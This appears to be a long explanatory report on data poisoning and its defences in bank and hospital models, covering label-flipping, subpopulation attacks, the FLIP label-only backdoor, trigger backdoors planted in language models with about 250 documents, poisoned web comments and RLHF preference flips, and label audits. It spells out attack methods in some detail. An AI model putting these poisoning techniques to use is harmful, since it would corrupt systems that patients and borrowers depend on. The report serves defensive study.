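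This happens easily in the five-patient example. After the last dose is changed to 0, the fitted line is flat at 4 mg, and the residuals from x = 1 to x = 5 are 2, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The true record at x = 4 therefore fits as badly as the altered one at x = 5. If TRIM fits the line to four of the five records, it has five possible starting subsets, and the result depends on which record the starting subset leaves out.

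| Record left out at the start | First line | Record with the largest residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 (altered) | Slope 2, the true line | x = 5 | True line, error 0 |
| x = 4 | Slope −0.57 | x = 4 | Stuck without x = 4, error 4.3 |
| x = 3 | Flat at 3.5 | x = 4 | Leaves out x = 4 next and gets stuck there |
| x = 2 | Flat at 4 | A tie between x = 4 and x = 5 | Depends on how the program breaks ties |
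| x = 1 | Slope −1 | x = 1 | Stuck without x = 1, error 7.5 |

If a defender starts TRIM by leaving out the record at x = 4, TRIM discards a true record, keeps the false one, and produces a model that gives large patients less than small ones. Three of the five starts are certain to fail. The defender can avoid this by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest error, which here is the true line.

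Random restarts of this kind are of limited help in a large data set. If 200 of 1,000 records are false, almost any random selection of 800 will contain about 160 false ones, so the first fitted lines will all be similar. Small groups vary more. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used this variation in a defence called Proda, described in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. Proda fits a model to each of many small random groups, finds the records closest to each model, refits the model to those records, and keeps the version with the lowest error. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random group of 5 records has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no false ones. With 29 such groups, the chance that every group contains a false record falls to 1 in 100,000.

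But each group needs more records than the model has features, so Proda takes a lot of computation when there are many features. A group of 50 has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing no poisoned records, so the same level of safety takes about 800,000 groups. The team's version of the warfarin data had 204 features, and they tested the defence with 3 of them.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

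TRIM also requires the number of poisoned records as an input, and a hospital that suspects tampering rarely knows it. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the correct number. When Müller and colleagues poisoned data at a rate of 4% and tried other estimates, the results were worse whether the estimate was too low or too high. A low estimate leaves false records in the data, while a high one makes TRIM discard the correct records that fit worst, which may belong to patients with unusual needs.

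iTrim estimates the poisoning rate by running TRIM with a series of guesses, such as 0%, 3% and 6%, and measuring the error on the records that remain. The error drops steeply while trimming still removes false records, but hardly falls further once they are gone, so iTrim stops where the curve flattens. On the warfarin data with 2% poisoning, it brought the median error back from 11.07 to 8.51, almost exactly the clean value, and the share of acceptable doses recovered completely.

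That result is impressive against Flip, whose false targets are all at the ends of the range. The curve bends sharply because those records fit so badly. An attacker who moves targets by less than the ordinary scatter in the data would not produce that bend.

### Attacks that stay within the noise

Zhang, Amin and Perakis tested small changes of this sort in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (November 2026). Their model predicts the cost of each road in a small grid, and a program then picks the cheapest route. They shifted the targets in 40% of the training records and left the features unchanged. Each shift was small compared with the normal noise but pointed in the direction most likely to change the chosen route. They scored each method by the extra cost of the routes it led to.

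The average extra cost was 0.826 with clean data, and the attack raised it to 0.859 when there was no defence. A version of TRIM that knew the true poisoning rate raised it further to 0.898, more than doubling the damage, and did worse than no defence in 84% of the 50 trials. The small shifts did not stand out, so trimming removed correct records as often as altered ones. But when 20% of the records had large random errors instead, the same method was the best of those tested and cut the extra cost from 0.960 to 0.854. Good results against random noise are therefore weak evidence that trimming will work against an attacker.

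Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, made stealth part of the attacker's goal. In their January 2026 paper the attacker chooses false records to maximise

a × (error of the trained model) − (1 − a) × (risk of detection)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at a = 0.1 almost entirely about staying hidden. The measure of risk is lowest when the false records lie about one standard deviation to one side of the true line, where many correct records lie as well. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

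The experiments used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with 253 to 9,868 training records and poisoning rates up to 45%. Each defence was measured by the percentage by which it reduced the error compared with an unprotected model. At a = 0.1, most of the defences increased the error, so a hospital or bank would have done better without them. Even at a = 1, some defences helped only when the poisoning rate was below about 15%.

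Part of this may come from how the team set up the defences. They set those that need a poisoning rate to reject 40% of the records, whatever the true rate, so at low rates these defences discarded a lot of good data. They also gave Proda groups of 5 records on data with 13 to 88 features, against its inventors' advice, so its results should count for less. A second experiment, on artificial data, avoided the first problem by giving TRIM the exact number of false records, but TRIM still failed once they exceeded about 24% of the data. By that point the false records had shifted the fitted line so far that the correct records had the larger residuals, so TRIM discarded the correct ones.

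An attacker who keeps each change small to avoid detection must alter many records, because each one has little effect on the model. If someone raises 30% of all warfarin doses by 8.5 mg a week, which is about the normal prediction error, the average recommendation goes up by about 2.6 mg. Raising only 1% of the doses by the same amount adds less than 0.1 mg. High poisoning rates are more plausible in the networks of identical sensors that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider, where one flaw lets an attacker into hundreds of devices, than in a hospital's records. An attack on a small group, however, doesn't require altering many records. If only 1% of patients have a certain gene variant, 1% of the records may be all the training data about them.

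### BayesClean

The same researchers propose a defence, BayesClean, that does not require guessing the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates both a prediction and its uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from the scatter of the data around the line and from doubt about where the line runs, which grows towards the edges of the data. False records that disagree with the rest increase the estimated scatter, which widens the band of plausible values.

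BayesClean then sorts the records by their distance from the prediction. In the experiments, it accepted records within 0.5 standard deviations, flagged those between 0.5 and 1.5 for a person to inspect, and rejected the rest. (The paper describes a band around the prediction, but its printed inequality is asymmetric and would accept any target recorded as zero.) In the five-patient example, a rough calculation with the ordinary least-squares formulas shows that the altered record is 0.87 standard deviations from the prediction and the correct record at x = 4 is 0.96 away. BayesClean can't distinguish them either, but it would flag both, and somebody could then look up the two prescriptions.

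BayesClean protected linear models about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them at rates above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. It protected neural networks less well, and both it and the other defences often increased the networks' error.

The tests also favour BayesClean in some ways. The attacker did not know about BayesClean, and one who did could choose values within the accepted band. The researchers scaled all the data with averages from the clean records, which a real defender would not have. They also had nobody to inspect the flagged records, so they rejected those as well. If errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of correct records lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so a hospital that copied this setting would discard well over half of its good data. A model with a dozen features might still work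 after that, but the training set would lose most patients whose needs differ from the average.

DUTI, a competing method in the same tests, looks for training records that conflict with a reference set of verified records. It also held up well at high poisoning rates on the loan data, where it had 101 verified records, and on the appliance data, where it had 296. It did badly on the Boston house price data, where it had eight verified records.

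## How few altered labels or documents are enough to do harm?

When labels are yes-or-no, the harm depends heavily on which ones an attacker flips. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels may lower a classifier's accuracy by only a few points, but flipping three well-chosen labels among 100,000 loans could, in principle, lead it to deny credit to a whole group of borrowers.

How many altered records are enough to do harm depends on how many correct records they must outweigh. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the whole data set, but one who wants to change decisions about a single group only has to outweigh the correct records about that group. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean data, there are no correct records to outweigh.

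### Random flips

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested the effect of random wrong labels on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The researchers mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images, trained three kinds of classifier on all 8,000, and measured accuracy on 2,000 correctly labelled images. With 20% wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a method that banks often use for credit scoring, fell from 90.1% to 83.0% on the digits. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost as much as one percentage point.

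*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a support vector machine, another common classifier, hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. This is plausible if there are many classes and the wrong labels are scattered among them, because the right label can still be the most common one for each kind of case.

With two classes, random flips have a simple effect. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines random noise as flipping each label with a fixed probability η, which is below one half. If a share p of some group of borrowers defaulted, the expected share of recorded defaults becomes

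p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + η(1 − 2p)

This moves every group's share towards 50% but never past it. The groups stay in the same order of risk, and with enough data a classifier that picks the more likely label will make the same choices as before.

A bank, however, might reject anyone whose risk of default exceeds 10%, rather than pick the more likely label. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, a group with a true risk of 5% appears to have a risk of 14%, and the bank turns its members away. Random flips can therefore do more harm to a credit model than the picture experiments suggest. They are also easy to notice, since the recorded default rate of the whole loan book would jump too.

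### Choosing which labels to flip

The same paper defines malicious noise, in which the attacker can alter only randomly selected records but chooses which of their labels to flip. An insider with access to the whole table can instead target the records most useful to the attack.

Records near the boundary between two decisions are especially useful to an attacker. For example, the bank with the 10% limit might have three groups of 200 past borrowers, with identical features within each group. A group needs 21 recorded defaults to exceed the limit. If 2 of its members really defaulted, the attacker has to relabel 19 repaid loans as defaults. If 10 defaulted, the attacker has to relabel 11, and if 18 defaulted, only 3. Three labels are 0.003% of 100,000 loans. An attacker who flipped labels at random across the loan book would need about 1,800 flips to add three defaults to that last group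 on average, because nearly all of the flips would affect borrowers outside it.

The people in this group were already near the boundary, and three flips raise their apparent risk only from 9% to 10.5%. Making a clearly good borrower look clearly bad takes more flips. In a real model, similar borrowers outside the group would also reduce the effect.

When a model has many features, an attacker can choose label flips whose effects add up. In logistic regression, each record contributes (y − p)x to the parameter update during training, where y is the label, p is the predicted probability and x is the list of features. Flipping a label from 0 to 1 adds x to that contribution. An attacker who wants to move the parameters in a certain direction therefore flips the labels of the records whose features point most strongly that way. Random flips move the parameters in many directions, so their effects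 partly cancel.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a rule for choosing which labels to flip in logistic regression and also tests it on small neural networks. The setting is distributed learning, in which several participants train a shared model and a server averages their updates. Chosen flips reduced accuracy more than a similar number of random flips. But the attacker in this setting can choose again in every round of training, whereas an insider who edits a stored table usually has to choose in advance.

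### One group at a time

An attacker who targets one group doesn't need such calculations. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who defines a group by its features, collects similar records, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The attacker adds α × m false records for a group of m records, so the relevant poisoning rate, α, is relative to the size of the group. If the group's features set it apart clearly enough, the model learns a separate rule for it, and predictions for other records hardly change.

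*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compares an optimised attack with a simple one that uses randomly picked records from the target group, with their labels flipped. The optimised attack reduced a support vector machine's accuracy on one group to 0%, while the simple attack reduced it to 2.8% with the same number of records. The simple attack worked less well as the group became larger and more varied, and much less well when the target was the whole population. The poisoning rate reached 10.5% in the most demanding case.

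Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such attacks. Dahme (2026) shows in *Poisoned Acoustics* that if a class makes up a share β of the cases, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β. If 1% of scans show a rare cancer, a model that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point. On a test set of 2,000 scans, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of about 90% up or down by roughly 0.7 points, so a hospital could easily dismiss the drop. Calculating accuracy separately for that cancer would reveal the failure, provided the test labels are correct. A poisoned group, such as self-employed borrowers in one town, is harder to find than a poisoned class because somebody has to think of checking that group.

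### FLIP: a backdoor made only of labels

Khan and Abusaqer also tested a conventional backdoor, which used a small white square in 5% of the training images as the trigger. At least 96.7% of test images with the square were then classified as the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on normal images hardly changed. This attack requires changing both the images and their labels. Annotators can usually change only the labels, so many researchers assumed that they could not plant a backdoor.

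*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the labels of training images. Training data affect a model only through the changes they cause in its parameters. The paper's attack, FLIP, therefore gives some genuine images false labels chosen to cause nearly the same changes as images with a trigger, which produces nearly the same backdoor.

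1. The attacker trains "expert" models on a copy of the data with a conventional backdoor, and saves their parameters at many points during training.
2. The attacker then looks for labels on the clean images that imitate this training. From a saved point θₖ, a training step on the backdoored data leads to θₖ₊₁, and a step on clean images with adjusted labels leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², which is the squared gap between the two results relative to the squared length of the step. At this stage labels can be fractional, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
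3. The attacker picks the images whose fractional labels most strongly favour a wrong class, flips those to that class, and restores the rest.

The victim's training data does not contain the trigger. Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They wanted the model to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture. The table gives their results for ResNet-32, a fairly small image network.

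| Labels flipped | Share of labels | Accuracy on normal images | Trucks with the trigger classified as deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips. It succeeded on 99.7% of the triggered trucks and lowered accuracy by about three points. An attacker who accepts 87% success lowers accuracy by less than one point, which a developer could easily attribute to an unlucky training run.

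The number of flips needed also depends on how the images are chosen. Jha and colleagues found that simpler selection methods needed about ten times as many. Of the 1,500 labels FLIP changed, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer", so an inspector who rechecked every truck would still miss about 200 flips.

FLIP's success rate depends on the trigger and the model. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, 1,500 flipped labels gave a success rate of 29.9%. With the wave pattern, the rate was 69.5% on an older type of network and about 40% on a large pre-trained one. Jha and colleagues reported 99.9% for a trigger of small patches in the corners, but Dey and Islam reached only 32.4% in the one run they report. The attacker also needs a substantial share of the victim's images, because the attack weakens as that share shrinks.

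Software that writes labels can pass on such a backdoor. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". When Jha and colleagues gave the teacher a conventional backdoor, the student responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time. When they used a version of FLIP to design the teacher's fractional answers, the student acquired the backdoor even though it had trained only on clean images.

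### 250 documents in a language model

Language models usually have no separate labels during pretraining, their first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, so the text serves as both features and target, and anyone who gets a document into the collection supplies both.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attacks on this stage need about the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones. Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of text that the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is an unrealistic amount of text, which suggested that large models were safer. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or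 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 would be 0.00025%.

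The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They found a similar pattern when they further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

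The likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. However, further training of the German-switching model on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

The poisoned share matters again when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in language models and found that it grows roughly as C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a equals 2 because the parameters move in proportion to ε and the error near its minimum grows with the square of that movement. A tenth of the poison would then do about a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, a was not a whole number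 and changed with model size and training length. Even so, the general damage from 250 documents in 100 million would be negligible.

### Why a fixed count is harder to defend against

Spot checks are almost useless against an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the collection. Suppose an inspector reads randomly chosen documents and recognises every poisoned one. If 0.1% of the documents are poisoned, the inspector has to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 250 out of 100 million are poisoned, the inspector has to read about 1.2 million. If the collection doubles in size, so does the number of documents to read, but the attacker still needs only 250. A quality standard that tolerates 0.1% bad documents would allow 100,000 of them in a collection of 100 million, 400 times as many as the attack needs.

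The attacker still has to get the documents into the collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on public web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they inserted false comments into copies of such pages, text extraction software kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes that feasible, though the team did not try it on live websites, where spam protection might stop many of the comments.

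Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments affect a model. They mixed in text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. But after post-training on examples of helpful answers, the preference was only 54.0%, compared with 51.3% in an unpoisoned model.

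This is compatible with the 250-document result, since a general preference has no trigger and has to compete with clean text. But it raises the question of whether a backdoor would survive the same later training. Souly and colleagues didn't test that for their pretraining attacks, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Nobody else seems to have repeated their main experiment at a similar scale.

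### Medical misinformation

A model that has learned false medical claims can repeat them in answer to ordinary questions, without any trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they took 100 billion tokens from The Pile, a widely used training collection that includes medical papers, and replaced one million of them (0.001%) with some 2,000 AI-generated articles containing vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

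*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this 4.8% increase occurred in answers to adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to draw out harmful statements. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US patient-safety agency, notes that the study was a simulation. The figure therefore measures harmful text, not injured patients, and its importance depends on how often the unpoisoned model already gave harmful answers.

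The share of 0.001% makes the attack look more efficient than it probably was. The effect of the false articles depended mainly on how much correct text about vaccines the collection contained, and hardly at all on the rest of the collection. If The Pile had, say, nine million tokens of sound text on vaccines, the one million false tokens would make up a tenth of the training text on the subject.

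The poisoned model scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks. These cover many subjects, so Dahme's limit applies to them too. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines, getting them all wrong lowers the score by one percentage point. Many benchmarks also ask the model to choose among given answers, and a model that chooses correctly can still add something false when it writes freely. A hospital would have to test the subjects where false advice is most dangerous, using questions like those its patients and staff ask.

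Two studies of clinical systems deal with a related attack, on the documents a system looks up to answer a question. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers were more successful at making a system retrieve false material as the share of poisoned entries rose, and the increase was already noticeable at small shares. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) provides test cases with plausible but misleading material, including hundreds based on outdated guidelines. An outdated guideline may be especially hard to spot because it was once correct and may carry a genuine source. These attacks need no retraining, and a hospital can stop them by removing the document, whereas false text in the training data continues to affect the model until somebody retrains or repairs it.

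### Flipping preference labels

Developers also use labels to teach a language model which answers people like. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, which is a preference label. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model that gives each answer a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is assumed to be

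1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. An annotator for a hospital's chatbot could corrupt it by regularly preferring reassuring answers to those that tell the patient to see a doctor.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculated how many flips such an attacker needs at the very least. They start from a set of flips that would produce the reward model the attacker wants. Many other sets of flips produce the same reward model, because it describes each answer by a limited number of features and cannot register every detail of the labels. Let v be the part of the planned changes that the reward model does register, with one entry for each comparison. Then

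minimum number of flips ≥ (sum of the squared entries of v) / (largest entry of v, ignoring its sign)

Suppose the reward model scores answers only by length, and annotators have compared five pairs of answers and preferred the shorter one each time. In four pairs the longer answer has 100 extra words, and in the fifth it has 400. An attacker plans to flip the first four labels so that length no longer affects the score. The best-fitting reward model depends only on the total number of extra words in the longer answers labelled as preferred. The four flips bring that total to 400, but flipping the fifth label alone does the same. Here v is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8), the sum of the squares is 0.8, and the bound is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so no attack can achieve this result with fewer than one flip.

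A defender can use the bound to judge how many labels to entrust to an unknown annotator, but the bound depends on idealised assumptions: the attacker knows the features and the data, training finds the best possible reward model, and the attacker can change fractions of a label. The guarantee becomes much weaker when the features change during training.

The team also tested real language models with an existing attack that makes their answers longer. On a set of 160,800 comparisons, flipping 5% of the labels, or about 8,000, made the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters 163% longer on average. After the team's method removed a fifth of those flips, the answers were still 127% longer. For a smaller model, the method removed 30% of the flips, but the effect fell by half, from 55% to 27%. It removed no flips on a set of 3,820 comparisons, where the model had more features than training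 comparisons. A large set of comparisons contains more redundancy, which gives the attacker more ways to reach the same goal with fewer flips.

Thousands of flipped labels are far more than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor. Here the attacker wants to change how the model answers every question, so the labels from all the honest annotators counteract the flipped ones.

### Which results apply to banks and hospitals?

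Attacks that target one group carry over most directly to deployed high-risk systems. They work on the simple models that banks use, they need no special input once the model is in use, and anyone who can edit the right labels can try them. The number of altered labels needed depends on how many correct records the group has and how much the model learns about it from similar people, so patients with rare diseases and members of small minorities are the most exposed.

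The number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share when a hospital adapts a ready-made language model with its own records. Souly and colleagues saw this pattern with data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, a realistic size for such a project. The hospital can inspect these examples, unlike the web pages used to train the original model. But a trigger that produces gibberish is a nuisance that staff would report. Nobody has shown at the same scale that 250 documents can teach a model to give a subtly wrong dose and that this behaviour survives the later stages of training.

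FLIP is still mainly a laboratory result. The attacker has to obtain the images, train dozens of expert models, and later add the trigger to a patient's scan before the hospital's software reads it. Someone who can do all that probably has easier ways to cause harm. Yet a hospital can't assume it is safe from backdoors just because nobody has altered its training scans.

In a loan table, the attacker may not need FLIP, because the data may already contain a usable trigger, such as a requested sum ending in 37. If about one in a hundred sums ends this way, a data set of 100,000 loans with a 5% default rate would contain about 1,000 such loans, including 50 defaults. Flipping those 50 labels would make all 1,000 loans appear to have been repaid. Whether this produces a backdoor depends on the model. A simple credit score that treats the sum as a single number can't single out its last two digits,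 however many labels the attacker flips. A more flexible model, or one that receives the digits as separate features, could learn to treat sums ending in 37 as safe after the attacker flips only 0.05% of the labels.

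## Can altered labels be found before training?

A defender can often find altered labels in a collection of pictures, because a truck labelled "deer" still looks like a truck. Altered labels are much harder to find in a table of loans, because borrowers with similar recorded details often have different outcomes. A label audit checks for wrong or altered labels before anyone trains a model on them. Most audits give each record a suspicion score, which measures how badly its label fits the rest of the data. The organisation then deletes the records with the highest scores or has somebody inspect them.

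### Neighbours and class averages

The simplest audit compares a record's label with the labels of the records most like it. The neighbour disagreement of record i is

d(i) = (number of its k nearest neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose a chest scan is labelled "healthy", but four of the five most similar scans are labelled "disease". Its score is then d = 4/5 = 0.8. A common rule flags every record with a score above 0.5, meaning that most of its neighbours have a different label.

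Comparing images pixel by pixel reveals little about what they show, so the audit first needs an encoder. This is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), with similar images getting similar lists. Tables already consist of features, so they don't need an encoder.

A second audit compares each record with the average of every class. Its score is

p(i) = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of its own label)

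A picture labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.4 to the average cat and 0.7 to the average dog scores 0.3. A picture closest to the average of its own class scores zero. Flipped records distort these averages, which Dey and Islam call prototypes, because dogs labelled "cat" pull the average cat towards dogs. They therefore drop the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculate the average.

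### Confident learning

A third audit compares the labels with a model's predictions. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a version that many later studies use as a baseline.

1. The defender splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no record's own label influences its prediction.
2. For each class, the defender averages the predicted probability of that class over all records that carry its label. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
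3. A record is suspect if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, the most probable one counts.
4. The defender removes the suspect records and trains the final model on the rest.

The separate thresholds help when one class is rare. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers default, and the model gives defaulters an average default probability of 20%. A loan labelled "repaid" with a predicted default probability of 30% is then suspect, even though the model gives repayment a higher probability. But if the model is well calibrated, 70% of such borrowers did repay, so most of these labels are correct.

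Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds label errors exactly. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, as when annotators confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. An attacker who relabels only self-employed borrowers in one town violates this condition.

Honest errors can also escape an audit that looks for disagreement between a model and the labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard collection of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels, from 1.5% of the résumés to 31.3% of the letters. The best published model agrees with the collection's test labels 98.8% of the time. If the test set has the usual share of errors, the model disagrees with at most about one wrong label in nine. It has evidently learned to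 predict the others, so the audit would miss them. It could also miss the changes made by an attacker who consistently relabels one kind of record.

### SPECTRE

Spectral methods search for poisoned records by examining the internal representations of a model already trained on the suspect data. They were designed for backdoors and rely on poisoned examples forming a distinct cluster within the class the attacker chose. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) improved on the earlier method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018).

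1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the numbers that each example produces in one of its middle layers.
2. For the class under suspicion, SPECTRE reduces these numbers (4,096 per picture in one experiment) to the few directions in which the examples vary most.
3. It estimates the average and spread of the clean examples with statistics that tolerate some false ones.
4. It rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. A small shift in a direction where clean examples hardly differ now stands out.
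5. It deletes the examples that lie furthest out, and the defender trains a new model on the rest.

Step 4 is the main improvement. In one test, 125 poisoned pictures among 5,000 clean ones created a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. The earlier method deleted clean pictures and left the backdoor in place, while SPECTRE removed it completely. The number of examples SPECTRE deletes is 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, so, like TRIM, it depends on a number the defender doesn't know.

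### Testing records against a reference set

If the organisation has a reference set of verified examples, it can measure directly whether a record harms the model. It trains the model with and without the record, and removes the record if including it lowers accuracy on the reference set. However, with 500 verified loans, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and one record among 100,000 will almost never change it by even one step. The test works better on batches of records, such as all those labelled by one annotator.

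Influence functions use the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how a single record affects a model, without retraining it. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels of one class in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and found that the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

The make-up of the reference set matters as well as its size. *SAGE* (2026) describes a defence that compares training images with verified examples, both clean ones and a few known to be poisoned. The defence wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the clean examples represented all classes equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn without regard to class. In the second case, it also sometimes found fewer poisoned images. A bank whose reference set contains no self-employed borrowers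 cannot use it to detect harm to them.

### The same test on three sets of features

When an audit misses altered labels, the cause could be either the test or the features. To find out which, Dey and Islam kept the test fixed and changed only the features. They used FLIP, the label-only backdoor, to flip 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 so that a model trained on them would classify dogs with a faint wave pattern as cats. They then ran the neighbour test with k = 20.

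They measured the result by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered record gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
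| DINOv2, a public encoder that never saw any of the labels | 0.967 |
| The same network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The third row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need an audit. It shows that this kind of network produces excellent features for finding altered labels if it has not been trained on false ones. Training on a dog labelled "cat" moves the picture's features towards those of the cats, so by the end its neighbours are also labelled "cat". A defender who searches for altered labels using the features of a model trained on them is relying on evidence that the attacker has already influenced.

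Checking labels early in training may also help. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that a network has not yet fitted its wrong labels after two passes through the data. At that stage, counting the images on which the model and label disagree estimated the share of wrong labels as well as the paper's own audit did. On three image collections, at least 93% of the labels the audit flagged were wrong on average, and on clean data it flagged no more than 1%. Because such an audit misses errors more often than it raises false alarms, the share it flags is a rough minimum for the true share of wrong labels. A hospital could use that minimum to reject a supplier's whole batch of scans without knowing exactly which labels are wrong.

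### What the audits delete, and what survives

With the cut-off at 0.5, the neighbour test flagged 2,728 images. About 1,016 of them had altered labels, which was 67.7% of all the altered labels, and about 1,712 had correct ones. False alarms outnumbered altered labels despite the test's AUROC of 0.967, because only 3% of the labels in the data had been altered.

Dey and Islam then deleted suspect images, retrained the model and tried the backdoor again. They used the neighbour test to decide how many images to delete and the prototype test on DINOv2 features to decide which ones. For comparison, they ran SPECTRE, which FLIP's inventors recommend.

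| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

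Both defences stopped the truck attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype audit deleted about 6% of the data. This is partly because a defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so SPECTRE has to remove data from all ten. If the defender knew the class, SPECTRE would be roughly as efficient as the prototype audit on dogs and cats. The prototype audit is also faster. Running the encoder over the images takes about 8% as long as training the model once, whereas SPECTRE needs a complete extra training run before it can score anything.

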